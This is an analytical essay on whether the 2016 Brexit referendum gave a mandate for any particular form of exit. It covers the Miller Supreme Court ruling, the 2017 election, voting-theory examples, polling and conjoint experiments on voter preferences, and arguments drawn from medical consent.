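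May had told her party's conference that triggering Article 50 was up to "the Government alone". Ministers relied on the royal prerogative, the powers, including making and leaving treaties, that they exercise in the monarch's name without asking Parliament. She said people who wanted Parliament to vote first were "trying to subvert" democracy, not standing up for it.

Gina Miller, an investment manager, and Deir Tozetti Dos Santos, who had voted Leave, took the government to court. According to Kluwer Patent Blog's *Brexit judgment* (2016), Dos Santos said the referendum was about restoring the supreme authority of Parliament, not replacing the influence of Brussels with unchecked power for ministers. May partly agreed, naming parliamentary sovereignty at Lancaster House as one of the reasons for leaving. Her government was then awaiting a ruling on whether it could give notice to leave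 without Parliament.

The High Court ruled against the government in November 2016, and the *Daily Mail* printed photographs of the three judges under the headline "Enemies of the People". On 24 January 2017 the Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal by eight votes to three.

The UK Supreme Court majority began with the *European Communities Act 1972*, in which Parliament had made EU law a source of law in Britain. Leaving would cut off that source and remove rights that people could enforce in British courts. Ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law, so they needed an Act of Parliament before giving notice to leave. An Act passed afterwards would have been too late, because the judges assumed, as both sides had asked them to, that nobody could withdraw the notice.

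The government's lawyers replied that the referendum had changed the position, because Parliament could not have put the question to the voters and meant it to come straight back to Parliament. The judges rejected this argument because it assumed what the government had to prove, that Parliament had intended the referendum to have a legal effect. They added that Parliament had required both a referendum and legislation in the *European Union Act 2011* before ministers could agree to certain changes in the EU, which showed that it could want both.

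The judges said that the effect of a referendum depends on the statute that authorises it. The 2015 Act attached no consequence to either answer, unlike the 2011 statute on the alternative vote. Ministers' public remarks about the vote could not give the result legal effect, because they "are not law: they are statements of political intention". In any case, ministers normally make such remarks on behalf of the government, which cannot speak for Parliament.

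Judging by the court's own summary, reprinted in Valerie Vaz MP's *The Supreme Court judgement on Article 50*, the three dissenting judges did not base their case on the will of the people either. Lord Reed thought that Parliament had given effect to EU law only for as long as Britain belonged to the EU, so ending membership did not contradict the 1972 Act. Lord Carnwath argued that giving notice would not itself change any law, since it only began a political process that Parliament would have to complete.

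The majority wrote that until Parliament acted on the result, "its force is political rather than legal". The result could give people reasons to use their powers in a particular way, including the fear of losing their seats, but it could not settle who held those powers. The judges treated a House of Commons resolution in the same way. In December 2016 MPs had called on ministers to give notice by the end of March. The judges said this was an important political act but could not affect the legal question, because a resolution is not a statute.

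The referendum had great political force. Most MPs had wanted Britain to stay in the EU, but in February 2017 they voted by 498 to 114 for a two-clause bill that let May give notice of withdrawal. They did not make her state her aims in the bill or bring a deal back to the voters. The House of Lords rejected a proposal to commit the government to staying in the single market by 299 votes to 136. Labour, the main opposition party, declined to support the proposal on the grounds that this would mean acting "as if the referendum hadn't happened". It thus came close to accepting that a vote to leave the EU was also a vote to leave the single market, although no court had held this and the question was not on the ballot paper.

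### The 2017 election

May gave notice on 29 March 2017 that the UK would leave the EU. Three weeks later she called a general election, hoping for a larger majority to support her in the negotiations. She had ruled out an election before 2020 when she launched her leadership campaign. On 8 June the Conservatives raised their share of the vote from 36.9% to 42.4% but lost their majority in the Commons, and they then governed with the help of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party.

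Both sides claimed a mandate from the 2017 election result. Opponents of a hard Brexit said that voters had refused May the authority to pursue one. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, called the result a defeat for Brexit itself, although her own party had lost seats and votes. Bongardt and Torres argued on a London School of Economics blog that the result supported Brexit, because some 85% of voters had backed the Conservatives, Labour or the UK Independence Party, all of which promised to respect the referendum. The Liberal Democrats offered a second referendum and won only about 7% of the vote. Bongardt and Torres added that nearly all MPs in the new Parliament, unlike those elected in 2015, had stood on a promise to leave.

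Readers of the blog objected that people had voted about austerity and the health service, or had voted Labour to stop the Conservatives. In Canterbury, which had elected a Conservative at every general election since 1918, Remain supporters had helped Labour win. Bongardt and Torres replied that voters who strongly opposed Brexit could have chosen the Liberal Democrats or the Scottish National Party. But few of them had much choice, because the Scottish National Party stands only in Scotland, and in most seats a vote for the Liberal Democrats could not affect who won. Bongardt and Torres also took the scarcity of debate about Brexit during the campaign as a sign that people had accepted it, though it could equally mean that they were voting about something else.

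Like the referendum, the 2017 election did not show which kind of Brexit most voters wanted. By Bongardt and Torres's count, about 44% of voters supported parties that favoured a hard Brexit. They reach 85% only by adding Labour, which they say did not discuss what type of Brexit it wanted. The election reasonably supports the claim that most voters would accept leaving, or at least did not mind enough to vote against it, but it does not show a majority for May's version.

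### Weale's case against a popular will

In November 2018 May told the Commons that the referendum had given Parliament "an instruction". The Green MP Caroline Lucas, who had provoked the remark, wanted another vote because she thought the will of the people had changed. The political theorist Albert Weale thought both were talking nonsense, and explained why in openDemocracy's *Second referendum, yes. Will of the People, no*.

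Weale first objects to the word "instruction". He argues that someone told to climb the stairs three times knows what to do, but someone told only to climb higher, and not whether to use the stairs, a ladder or the wall, has received no instruction at all. This goes too far, because staying on the ground would clearly disobey it. Voters had told politicians one thing they could act on, to end membership. Weale is right that politicians could not have worked out the rest from the result.

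Weale's main argument is that there is no popular will, independent of the voting rules, for a vote to uncover. A large group can have a single will if all its members agree, but the British did not agree in 2016. When people disagree, their opinions have to be combined by a rule. Different rules can give different results, and no single rule is obviously correct. If Parliament had required a minimum turnout or more than a simple majority, the same opinions might have produced no change. With three options on the ballot paper, quite possibly none would have won a majority. Lucas was wrong for the same reason as May. Many individuals had changed their minds since 2016, but there was no collective will that could have changed.

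Weale thinks referendums can be justified because they may involve more people in a decision, treat voters equally or reconcile the losers to the result. Weale favours a second one on Brexit for reasons like these.

Some people appeal instead to sovereignty, arguing that in a democracy the people rule, so their decision must stand. Weale, in *A Second Brexit Referendum*, answers that the sovereign is whoever makes the rules about who has the last word, rather than whoever has it. The social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb supposedly agreed that Sidney would take the important decisions and Beatrice the unimportant ones, but Beatrice decided which were important. In the same way, voters have the last word on a question only if a constitution gives it to them, as Ireland's does on constitutional amendments. In 2015 Parliament handed one decision to British voters, but since no Parliament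 can bind the next, a later one could revise the outcome. Weale adds that this might be unwise.

This fits the Miller judgment well, but a believer in popular sovereignty can still object. Weale says that constitutional rules last only through "continued political agreement". If so, the public can withdraw that agreement, and people might stop accepting the rules of a Parliament that ignored a vote it had promised to honour. MPs had this danger in mind in February 2017, and Weale's argument about legal authority does not remove it.

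### One result, several sets of preferences

An invented example with 100 voters shows how much a two-option ballot can hide. Remain is the first choice of 48 voters. Another 27 rank soft Brexit first, then Remain, then hard Brexit. The last 25 rank hard Brexit first, then Remain, then soft Brexit, perhaps because they think following EU rules without a vote on them is worse than being a member.

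If everyone whose first choice is some form of exit marks Leave, Leave wins by 52 to 48. But Remain beats each form of exit separately. Against soft Brexit, the 25 hard Brexit supporters join the 48 Remain supporters, and Remain wins by 73 to 27. Against hard Brexit, the 27 soft Brexit supporters join the 48, and Remain wins by 75 to 25. This makes Remain a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Weale thinks a ballot with three options should be counted in a way that finds the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

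Leave wins here only because each group of Leave voters hopes to get the version of Brexit it prefers. Leave would have lost if the government had announced either version beforehand. If it had announced a soft Brexit, 25 Leave voters would have switched to Remain, and 27 would have switched if it had announced a hard one.

The example proves that a majority for leaving need not include a majority for any particular way of leaving. British voters in 2016 may not have had these preferences, since other rankings produce the same ballot result, as the table shows. Throughout the table, first choices stay the same and Remain voters are assumed to prefer soft Brexit to hard.

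| Head-to-head vote | Both Leave groups put Remain second | Both Leave groups put Remain last | Only the soft Brexit group puts Remain last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain or soft Brexit | Remain, 73–27 | Soft Brexit, 52–48 | Remain, 73–27 |
| Remain or hard Brexit | Remain, 75–25 | Hard Brexit, 52–48 | Hard Brexit, 52–48 |
| Soft or hard Brexit | Soft Brexit, 75–25 | Soft Brexit, 75–25 | Soft Brexit, 75–25 |

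If both Leave groups put Remain last, a majority prefers either form of exit to staying, and a majority also prefers soft Brexit to hard Brexit. In that case, a politician would have been right to say that the people wanted to leave, but not that they wanted a hard Brexit.

The final column helps Weale most, because it rules out the reply, available in the original example, that the people had a will to remain and the ballot failed to reveal it. In this column only the soft Brexit group puts Remain last, so the majorities go round in a circle: Remain beats soft Brexit, soft Brexit beats hard Brexit, and hard Brexit beats Remain. If Parliament voted first between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, whichever option it kept back for the second vote would win. Whoever set the order would have chosen the outcome, and nobody could sensibly call it the will of the people.

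Because the referendum result was close, relatively few voters could have made the difference. If about 635,000 Leave voters, fewer than 4% of those who voted Leave, preferred staying in the EU to a hard Brexit, Remain would have beaten hard Brexit in a direct vote, provided that the same people voted and no Remain voter switched the other way. The same holds for soft Brexit. The count on 23 June did not record these preferences, so only surveys that asked about the separate options could show whether that many voters held them.

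### What the majority did share

Defenders of May's course can accept all of this arithmetic and still argue that more than 17 million people voted to end Britain's membership of the EU, which was the only issue on the ballot. How those people would have voted on other questions does not invalidate that vote.

Majorities of this kind are also ordinary. People who vote out a government often disagree about what should replace it, and some end up with policies they like less than the old ones. A party that wins on a promise to reduce immigration or improve hospitals still has to decide how. Ministers routinely fill in such details, and few people think they lose their mandate by doing so. Little would change if a majority had to agree on every detail first.

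This is a good answer to the claim that the referendum authorised nothing, but a weaker defence of the particular exit May chose. In the original example, the details left to ministers matter more to every Leave voter than the decision to leave, since each would rather stay than accept the other group's version. Voters can also replace a government if they dislike the details it chose, and the next government can usually repeal them, but a country that has left the EU can rejoin only if every member agrees.

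Tim Farron, the Liberal Democrat leader, told MPs in early 2017 that "voting for departure is not the same as voting for a destination". Muller (2017), in *How far was the Brexit vote "the will of the people"*, takes up a comparison, also made by Farron, with a 52 to 48 win for Remain, after which nobody would have thought that the government could join the euro without another referendum. The cases are not quite parallel, because after a Leave win ministers had to choose a new arrangement, and any choice would go beyond what the ballot paper said.

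May could reasonably claim the right to choose a form of exit, subject to Parliament, and at Lancaster House she gave some real arguments for her choice. Her claim that voters had already made that choice was much weaker, and it allowed her to treat disagreement about the single market as a refusal to accept the referendum. Weale thought that the narrow vote, and how little agreement there was on what it meant, were reasons to explore the alternatives with other parties. May did not open formal talks with Labour on a compromise until April 2019, after MPs had rejected her deal three times.

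## 2016 to 2019: what voters expected and what they would accept

Theresa May said that people had voted to leave the single market, and her opponents said they had not. Both sides had survey evidence to consult. Before the referendum, researchers had asked thousands of people what they thought leaving would involve, and afterwards they asked thousands more which kinds of exit would honour the result.

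### What voters expected

In the run-up to the vote, the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked people what Britain would have to accept to keep unrestricted access to the single market from outside the EU. The possible conditions were payments to the EU, single market rules and free movement. Grynberg, in *Would British citizens vote differently now that they know more*, reports that 34.3% of respondents thought the EU would insist on all three, while 14.4% thought it would drop all three. The rest, about half, expected it to drop only some.

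Voters had heard conflicting predictions about the deal Britain could get from the EU. Michael Gove had said that Britain would "hold all the cards" because German carmakers and French farmers would not want to lose their British customers. David Cameron and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had warned that Britain could not keep the benefits of membership without the obligations, and they turned out to be right. The EU also had a reason to be strict that had little to do with trade, since a generous deal might tempt other members to leave.

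People with different expectations voted very differently. Grynberg, Stefanie Walter and Fabio Wasserfallen estimated that a respondent who was very pessimistic about the EU's conditions had a 23.4% probability of voting Leave, compared with 71.2% for an otherwise identical respondent who was very optimistic.

Some of that gap probably comes from people who had already decided to vote Leave and found it comfortable to believe the EU would be generous. UK in Changing Europe's *Brexit and public opinion 2019* (2019), a collection of academic essays, describes this kind of motivated reasoning on both sides and reports no evidence that Remain voters were better informed. So Leave might still have won if everyone had understood the EU's position.

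Fisher and Renwick (2018), in *The UK's referendum on EU membership of June 2016*, give some reason to think that expectations did influence votes. They used the same survey, which had asked nearly 31,000 people in April 2016 about ten possible effects of leaving. If people had simply been justifying a decision already made, their answers on different subjects should have been closely related, but their expectations for the economy and for immigration were only moderately related.

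On most subjects, the most common answer was that leaving would make little difference. About a third of respondents expected the economy to get worse, a third expected no change and a quarter expected it to improve. But 54% thought immigration would fall, and only 10% thought it would rise. Most people wanted it to fall, so lower immigration was the one benefit of leaving that most voters both wanted and expected.

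Fisher and Renwick found that people who felt sure about what would happen after a Leave win were more likely to vote Leave, while people who answered "don't know" leaned towards Remain. Many Leave voters do not seem to have thought they were taking a gamble, which does not fit very well with May's later statement that people had voted knowing the road ahead would be uncertain. Fisher and Renwick also found no steady rise in certainty over the two months before the vote, and suggest that the campaign may have "added as much confusion as information". The people on their panel were unusually interested in politics, though, and may have had less to learn than other voters.

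### Expectations changed more than votes did

According to Grynberg, 65.9% of Leave voters believed at the time of the referendum that Britain could have unrestricted access to EU markets without free movement. Two years later, after the EU had repeatedly refused this, 46.6% still believed it. Only 8.7% of Leave voters and 5.7% of Remain voters said they would vote differently in a new referendum, and those whose expectations had changed were no more likely to say so than anyone else. If expectations had decided votes in 2016, quite a few of these people should have changed sides.

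Grynberg's explanation is that people had come to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers, and felt more strongly about this than about any political party. Another possibility is that many Leave voters had hoped for market access but would have voted to leave without it. In that case, their mistake about the EU weakened their consent less, because their consent did not depend on getting that access. The survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It also covered only whether people still wanted to leave, and someone can still want to leave while objecting to every form of exit on offer.

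Expectations about immigration fell sooner. Just before the referendum, 64% of voters thought that leaving would reduce immigration, but by September 2016 only 38% did (Curtice 2019, *Have the Politicians Delivered?*). Negotiations had not yet begun, so the EU's conduct cannot explain the drop. Leave campaigners may have contributed to it, since Daniel Hannan played down the prospect of a large reduction the day after the vote.

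### What would respect the result?

Pollsters also asked which outcomes would respect or honour the referendum. These questions come closer to measuring the scope of consent than questions about preferences do, because a person can dislike a form of exit and still agree that the vote covered it.

In an August 2016 poll for Michael Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, 61% of all voters said Britain would have honoured the result if it still had full access to the single market. But only 21% said so if EU citizens could still come to live and work in Britain, and 19% if Britain still paid into the EU budget, according to *Would you consider that the UK had left the EU* on What UK Thinks, a website that collects polls on Europe. Since full access came with free movement and payments, a politician could have quoted the poll to support either staying in the single market or leaving it.

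YouGov avoided this problem by describing whole arrangements, including their drawbacks. In November 2016, 33% of voters thought an exit like Norway's would respect the result and 43% thought it would not (What UK Thinks, *If Britain leaves the EU and instead joins EFTA, like Norway*), while 65% thought a trade deal like Canada's would respect it (What UK Thinks, *If Britain leaves the EU and agrees a free trade deal*). The day after May's speech at Lancaster House, 62% said the sort of Brexit she had suggested would respect the referendum and 13% said it would not (What UK Thinks, *Do you think the sort of Brexit deal that Theresa May has*).

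These polls are better evidence for May's position than anything on the ballot paper. Most of the public, presumably including many Remain voters, thought her version of Brexit was a fair way to carry out the result, though the polls do not show that people had voted for it. Her plan was also still a list of aims, and nobody yet knew how much of it the EU would accept.

### An experiment with exit packages

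In *Policy Preferences and Policy Legitimacy After Referendums*, Hobolt, Tilley and Leeper (2020) tried to make people choose among the things they wanted, which ordinary polls don't require. They ran an experiment on 26 and 27 April 2017, a month after May gave notice of withdrawal and before the negotiations started. The participants were 3,293 members of YouGov's online panel, weighted to match the adult population.

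They used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between whole products instead of rating each feature separately. Here the products were possible exit agreements, each with eight features:

- controls on immigration
- the authority of EU law and the European Court of Justice
- the rights of EU citizens in Britain and British citizens in the EU
- continuing payments to the EU
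- a one-off payment to settle Britain's debts
- trade terms
- checks at the Irish border
- the date of leaving

Each feature came in several versions, ranging from close to membership to what would follow from no deal. A computer combined randomly chosen versions into packages and showed two packages side by side. Each respondent saw five pairs, which gave the researchers 32,930 packages to analyse. The descriptions avoided labels such as "hard Brexit" and "free movement".

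For each pair, respondents first had to choose the package they preferred. They then said which would "respect the result of the referendum", and could answer either one, both or neither.

To measure how much a feature mattered, the researchers took all the packages that contained one version of it and worked out how often people chose them. The other seven features varied at random, so their influence averaged out over thousands of packages. Remain voters, for example, chose 60% of the packages that let all EU citizens stay in Britain and 30% of those that made them all leave, so letting them stay raised a package's chances by about 30 percentage points. In an article on the experiment, Hobolt and Leeper warn against reading such figures like an ordinary poll. The 30% means that Remain voters put up with expulsion in three packages out of ten, because of what else was in the package or in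 the alternative, not that three in ten of them wanted to expel EU citizens.

The two sides differed most over immigration, EU law and the rights of EU citizens. Leave voters chose 34% of the packages that kept immigration from the EU unchanged, and Remain voters chose 47%. Even Remain voters preferred some change on EU law, though Leave voters felt more strongly. Leave voters preferred letting EU citizens apply for residence to letting them all stay (43%) or making them all leave (42%).

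Both groups wanted few trade barriers and a small one-off payment, and held similar views on the date. Trade terms divided them surprisingly little, given how much the Remain campaign had talked about the economy. Hobolt and colleagues suggest this was because both campaigns had promised some form of free trade. The Irish border hardly affected people's choices, though it later shaped the deal that May brought back.

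Respondents were more negative about whether the packages would respect the referendum. The average score was just above 0.3, meaning they thought only about three in ten would. Leave voters were less likely than Remain voters to think a package would respect the result. This held for every version of every feature, including those Leave voters liked best.

Leave and Remain voters also seem to have judged the packages differently. Leave voters tended to say that a package respected the result if it contained what they wanted. Remain voters' answers depended less on the details, and they often accepted that a feature they disliked might respect the vote, unless it threatened the rights of EU citizens. Hobolt and colleagues describe this as a degree of "losers' consent", a defeated side's willingness to accept what follows.

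### How much the averages can show

The averages that Hobolt and colleagues report do not establish their conclusion that no package could have satisfied either group. A Leave voter might think an exit respects the result only if it brings both full control of immigration and full independence from EU law. If each of these features has three equally likely versions, only one random package in nine contains both. Even among packages with full control of immigration, this voter approves of only one in three, because the other two keep some role for EU law. The voter's averages are all low, even though there is an exit the voter accepts completely.

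de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai make the general point that averages from these experiments depend on which combinations of features people see, including combinations that no negotiator would propose. YouGov's polls also suggest that a coherent exit could do much better than a random one. In March and June 2017, on either side of the experiment, 61% of voters said that the sort of Brexit May had suggested would respect the result. About a quarter of people answered "don't know" to that question. The experiment did not offer that answer, so some people who were merely unsure may have chosen "neither".

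The difference between Leave and Remain voters is more secure, since both groups judged the same random mixture of packages.

The results about preferences face a separate objection. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that averages of this kind can indicate the opposite of what most people prefer, because they combine how many people want something with how much they want it.

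In an invented example, packages have two features, immigration control (full or partial) and trade terms (good or bad), and each version appears half the time. Of 100 voters, 60 prefer full control but care more about trade. The other 40 prefer partial control and care about that most. When two packages differ on trade, the 60 choose by trade and ignore immigration, so they choose only 62.5% of the packages with full control. The 40 choose 25% of them. Together, the voters choose 47.5% of packages with full control and 52.5% of those with partial control, although a majority prefers full control.

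*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the average as a measure of how a change in one feature would affect a candidate's or party's expected share of the vote. That is more useful to someone designing a platform than to someone who wants to know what the majority had agreed to. Hobolt and colleagues cite an earlier version of the criticism and caution that their results describe choices between packages like the ones they tested. The criticism has less force against their figures on respecting the result, which count how often people judged that a package respected it.

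### Judging a real deal

Voters first had a specific deal to judge in November 2018. Under May's draft, Britain would leave the EU, pay what it owed and stay in the single market and customs union for a transitional period until December 2020. It would then negotiate a trade agreement, and free movement would end. If the talks failed, a "backstop" would avoid a hard Irish border by keeping the whole UK in a customs union, with Northern Ireland also following single market rules. The backstop would last until both sides agreed it was no longer needed.

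YouGov (2018) asked 1,311 people about these points on 15 November. Among Leave voters, 26% said that the deal respected the result and 58% said that it did not, compared with 33% and 41% of Remain voters. Leave voters were therefore again harder to satisfy than Remain voters, this time with a real proposal.

When YouGov offered a list of next steps, 40% of Leave voters wanted to leave without a deal, 23% wanted to accept the draft deal and 17% wanted to renegotiate. In a straight choice between the draft and no deal, 64% of Leave voters chose no deal. But 18% preferred a new referendum to leaving without a deal, and 27% preferred one to accepting the draft. Those who preferred a new referendum did not necessarily want to stay in the EU, and some Remain voters preferred these forms of exit to a new referendum. Still, the 2016 result was so close that if even a few Leave voters preferred staying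 to a particular form of exit, that form might have lacked a majority.

Curtice's survey gives a fuller picture of what Leave voters wanted. NatCen, a social research organisation, interviewed 2,654 people from its randomly selected panel in January and February 2019, after MPs had first rejected the deal.

| View in early 2019 | Leave voters | Remain voters |
|---|---|---|
| Favour free trade with the EU | 84% | 92% |
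| Favour making EU migrants apply like anyone else | 80% | 46% |
| Would allow free movement in return for free trade | 38% | 77% |
| Think Britain has got a bad deal | 66% | 64% |
| Think the deal leaves Britain too close to the EU | 39% | 9% |
| Think the relationship would be about right | 31% | 18% |
| Think the deal leaves Britain too distant from the EU | 26% | 70% |

Free trade and an end to free movement were both very popular with Leave voters when considered separately. When Curtice told people that they might have to choose, 61% of Leave voters refused to allow free movement in exchange for free trade. The share who would have accepted it was 38%, up from 30% in September 2016.

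Leave voters agreed that the deal was bad but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Curtice suggests that their expectations may have been too varied for any deal to satisfy them all. Two years earlier, half of them had expected a good deal, but only 6% thought Britain had got one.

Their disappointment did not turn them against leaving. Among people who would no longer vote Leave, 67% thought the deal was bad, but so did 63% of those who would vote Leave again. The two groups differed much more on the economy, which nearly two-thirds of the first group expected leaving to harm, against 15% of the second. By this stage the sample contained too many people who said they had voted Remain, which affects predictions about a new referendum more than comparisons among Leave voters.

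### Which exits Leave voters recognised

An exit like Canada's is the outcome that most Leave voters are most likely to have recognised as what they voted for. The public as a whole thought that it respected the result, and it would have brought full control of immigration and full legal independence, which Leave voters scored highest in the experiment. Most Leave voters did not see the Norway model that way, because it kept free movement. But more than a third of them were willing to accept free movement under such a deal in 2019, so some could have meant to vote for it.

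May's deal is harder to classify. It would have taken Britain out of the single market and ended free movement, as she had promised, but most Leave voters said that it did not respect the result. Perhaps this was because the backstop could have kept Britain in a customs union indefinitely. If so, many people had come to regard the customs union as decisive, although campaigners had hardly mentioned it in 2016.

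Leaving without a deal gained the most from the negotiations. In early 2019, 43% to 45% of all voters said it would respect the referendum, compared with 33% to 35% for the negotiated deal, according to What UK Thinks' *Do you think it would or would not respect the outcome*. But when the pollster Survation asked in January whether 2016 had been a vote for no deal, only 34% agreed, as What UK Thinks' *Do you agree or disagree that the vote to leave the EU* shows. Some people evidently thought that the referendum permitted leaving without a deal even though it had not been a vote for it.

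Support for no deal also depended heavily on which alternatives people were offered. When Jacob Rees-Mogg said in April 2019 that the public consistently preferred no deal, Full Fact (2019) called such claims misleading, because no deal came first in some polls and low in others. In separate choice experiments, RAND's *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?* (2018) found that people rejected no deal more firmly in 2018 than in 2017, and that even Leave voters were moving towards a softer exit. This is hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that 64% of Leave voters chose no deal over May's draft, unless many of them were rejecting her draft more than they were choosing no deal.

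Voters also judged ways of leaving by their effects. In March 2019 more than 40% thought an exit with significant losses of trade, investment and growth would not honour the result, and about a quarter thought it would, according to What UK Thinks' *Do you think it would or would not honour the result*. No government could have promised to avoid such losses, so on this view honouring the vote depended partly on things ministers did not control.

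All of these answers came after the vote, and the scope of consent depends on what people understood when they gave it. A Leave voter who said in 2019 that only no deal respected the result may have formed that opinion after the referendum. Hobolt and colleagues' finding that Leave voters tended to equate respecting the result with getting what they wanted makes this more likely. The surveys therefore show only roughly what Leave voters would have accepted in 2016, and that varied from one voter to another. But they are evidence against the idea that Leave voters thought they had given an open-ended mandate for every version of Brexit, since most of them rejected the first version that a government negotiated.

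## Whether Leave voters consented to whatever exit followed

From the week after the referendum until Britain left, doctors, lawyers and philosophers argued over whether Leave voters had agreed in 2016 to accept whatever exit they got. Most Leave voters disliked the first exit deal the government negotiated, but that doesn't settle the question, because people often dislike things they have agreed to. Critics said that Leave voters had lacked important information, that campaigners had misled them, that there was no single proposal for them to agree to, and that any consent they gave had lapsed before anyone acted on it. Answering one of these arguments does not necessarily answer the others.

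### The consent form

Phillip Lee, a GP and government minister, resigned in June 2018 over Theresa May's handling of Brexit. In PoliticsHome's *Government minister resigns with brutal attack on Theresa May's Brexit strategy*, Lee said that a doctor reviews a treatment that is not working and needs the patient's informed consent to what comes next. That November, the Conservative MP Sarah Wollaston and the Labour MP Paul Williams, who also had medical backgrounds, compared Brexit to major surgery in *There is no version of Brexit which will benefit the NHS* (Wollaston and Williams, 2018). They wrote that the country was going into the operating theatre on the basis of a "vague consent form", but accepted that people have a right to make risky decisions and that the public might choose to leave again. According to The BMJ, they joined Lee and Philippa Whitford, a surgeon and Scottish National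 Party MP, in tabling an amendment that would have made Parliament's approval of any deal conditional on a referendum.

In *Does the government still have valid consent for withdrawal from the EU?*, Peter Bailey, a Cambridge GP who had performed vasectomies since 1990, concluded that the consent of 2016 was no longer valid because so much important information had come to light since. He drew on the rules for medical consent. For much of his career, doctors told patients whatever a respectable body of medical opinion thought necessary. The Supreme Court changed this in 2015 in the Montgomery case, about a diabetic woman whose doctor had not warned her of a danger to her baby during birth. Doctors must now discuss any risk that would matter to the particular patient.

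English law requires less for consent than Bailey suggests. A patient who agrees to an operation and understands in broad terms what the surgeon intends to do has given real consent, so the operation is not an assault. If the surgeon did not disclose a serious risk, the patient can sue for negligence. By analogy, ministers who prepared no plan for leaving failed in a duty to the voters, but their failure did not invalidate the vote.

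Much then depends on whether Leave voters understood in broad terms what they were permitting. Wollaston thought they did not. In March 2019 she told MPs that a Norway-style exit, May's deal and no deal were "very different procedures", each with its own risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK's Withdrawal from the European Union Debate* (2019). If she was right, a vote to leave was like signing a consent form that said only "surgery". If the three were variations on one operation, the consent was valid and the complaint is about the quality of the advice. Voters probably differed on this. Someone who mainly wanted to end free movement would have seen the Norway model as a different operation, while someone who only wanted Britain out of the EU's political institutions might not have.

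When Wollaston made this speech, the Conservative MP Tim Loughton interrupted to say that the patient was the EU. She replied that it was a good thing he was not a surgeon if he could not recognise the patient. But the patient is hard to identify. A surgeon operates on the person who signed the consent form, whereas Brexit affected everyone in the country, and Wollaston herself complained that young people faced surgery because of a form their grandparents had signed. In medicine, one competent adult cannot consent for another. Medical ethics has no principle of majority rule, so the doctors needed to find one elsewhere to apply medical consent to a whole country, even for the second referendum they wanted.

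Philip Hammond, the chancellor, liked to say that people had not voted to make themselves poorer. A columnist replied in Prospect's *People didn't vote to make themselves poorer last June* (2017) that heavy drinkers do not vote for a hangover either, but they are partly to blame for it. The dangers of leaving were well known, the columnist argued, so voters would be "right to be appalled, but wrong to be surprised" if those dangers came about.

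It is fair to hold Leave voters partly responsible for the exit that followed, but people can be responsible for things they never consented to. A man who leaves his front door open is partly to blame for a burglary, but he has not given the burglar permission. Leave voters who believed the warnings about trade did accept that risk, but the Leave campaign had told voters that the warnings were scaremongering.

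### Misleading claims

Vote Leave's most famous claim, painted on the side of a bus, was that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week and that the health service could have the money instead. The figure did not subtract Britain's rebate, which never went to Brussels, or the money the EU spent in Britain. The UK Statistics Authority called it misleading before the vote. Wollaston, who had supported Leave for part of the campaign, told MPs in April 2019 that people on that side had admitted to her that the figure was gross, not net, but "were prepared to keep saying it" (Parallel Parliament, *Leaving the European Union*, 2019).

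According to a post on an LSE blog, the political scientist Alan Renwick and others warned in *The Telegraph* nine days before the referendum that a result is legitimate "only if voters can make an informed decision", and that the level of misinformation put this in doubt. The philosophy paper *Political Deliberation under Conditions of Deception* (2016) argues that serious deception invalidates an individual's deliberation, so it should also invalidate a public's.

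Four days after the result, Adam Wagner, a human rights lawyer who had voted Remain, gave the standard reply in UK Human Rights Blog's *Would a second EU referendum be undemocratic?* (2016). He wrote that if Britain reran every vote in which politicians had lied, it would rerun every vote. He thought a lie that went unexposed during the campaign might be different, but said these lies had been exposed and voters "simply didn't listen".

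Wagner's reply is convincing about mandates. Elections stand despite misleading claims because letting losers reopen any result by pointing to a falsehood would be worse. This reasoning gives less support to the claim that deceived voters consented.

It also matters who did the deceiving. A patient's consent is worthless if the surgeon lied about the operation, but most people would judge the surgeon less harshly if the patient's brother told the lie and the surgeon had no idea. English contract law makes a similar distinction, since someone tricked into a contract can usually escape it only if the other party told the lie or knew of it. In June 2016 the government was more like the surgeon who hadn't lied, because it had campaigned against Vote Leave and contradicted many of its claims. Within weeks, though, some of Vote Leave's leading figures were ministers. Wollaston complained in the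 same speech that many who had repeated the figure now sat on the front bench. A government that included them could hardly rely on the voters' beliefs in good faith.

The paper's argument is weakest where it compares the electorate to a deceived patient. A patient makes one decision, which the lie either affected or did not, but Leave voters responded to the lie in different ways. Some believed the £350 million figure on the Leave campaign's bus, some disbelieved it, and others had made up their minds years earlier. The lie may have invalidated the first group's consent but not the others', and nobody knows how large each group was. Remain campaigners also made doubtful claims, such as George Osborne's warning of an immediate emergency budget, which never came.

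### Seventeen million votes and many Brexits

By 2019, supporters of almost every form of exit were invoking the 17.4 million people who had voted Leave. *The Brexit mandate is dead in a ditch*, a philosophical essay in TheArticle, disputes the claim that usually accompanied this number, that Leave voters "knew what they were voting for". It argues that voters could have known what Leave meant only if it meant something definite. But people who claimed to have known gave contradictory accounts, and three years after the referendum Parliament had still not settled on a version. The essay concludes that nobody knew in 2016 what Leave meant.

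The essay compares the vote to a shell game, in which someone hides objects under cups and shuffles them. A player who turns over a cup can truthfully say "this is the object I chose", but they chose it only by choosing the cup, so the choice does not show that they preferred that object.

The essay starts with too strict a standard. It says that for the claim to be true, the eventual Brexit would have to match what each of the 17.4 million intended in every detail. By that standard, nobody could consent even to a haircut. The Leave option also wasn't "completely devoid of meaning", since it ruled out membership. And the shell game establishes less than it seems to, because people can consent to an outcome without preferring it. People who buy a lucky dip ticket have no preference for the prize they draw, because they don't know what it is, but they have agreed to take it.

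The essay considers a similar possibility, that a Leave vote licensed the government to decide what Brexit would be. That reading requires no claim about what voters knew, but a government that relies on it can no longer say that the people chose its particular version. Theresa May wanted to claim both that voters had chosen to leave the single market and that they had authorised her to make that choice.

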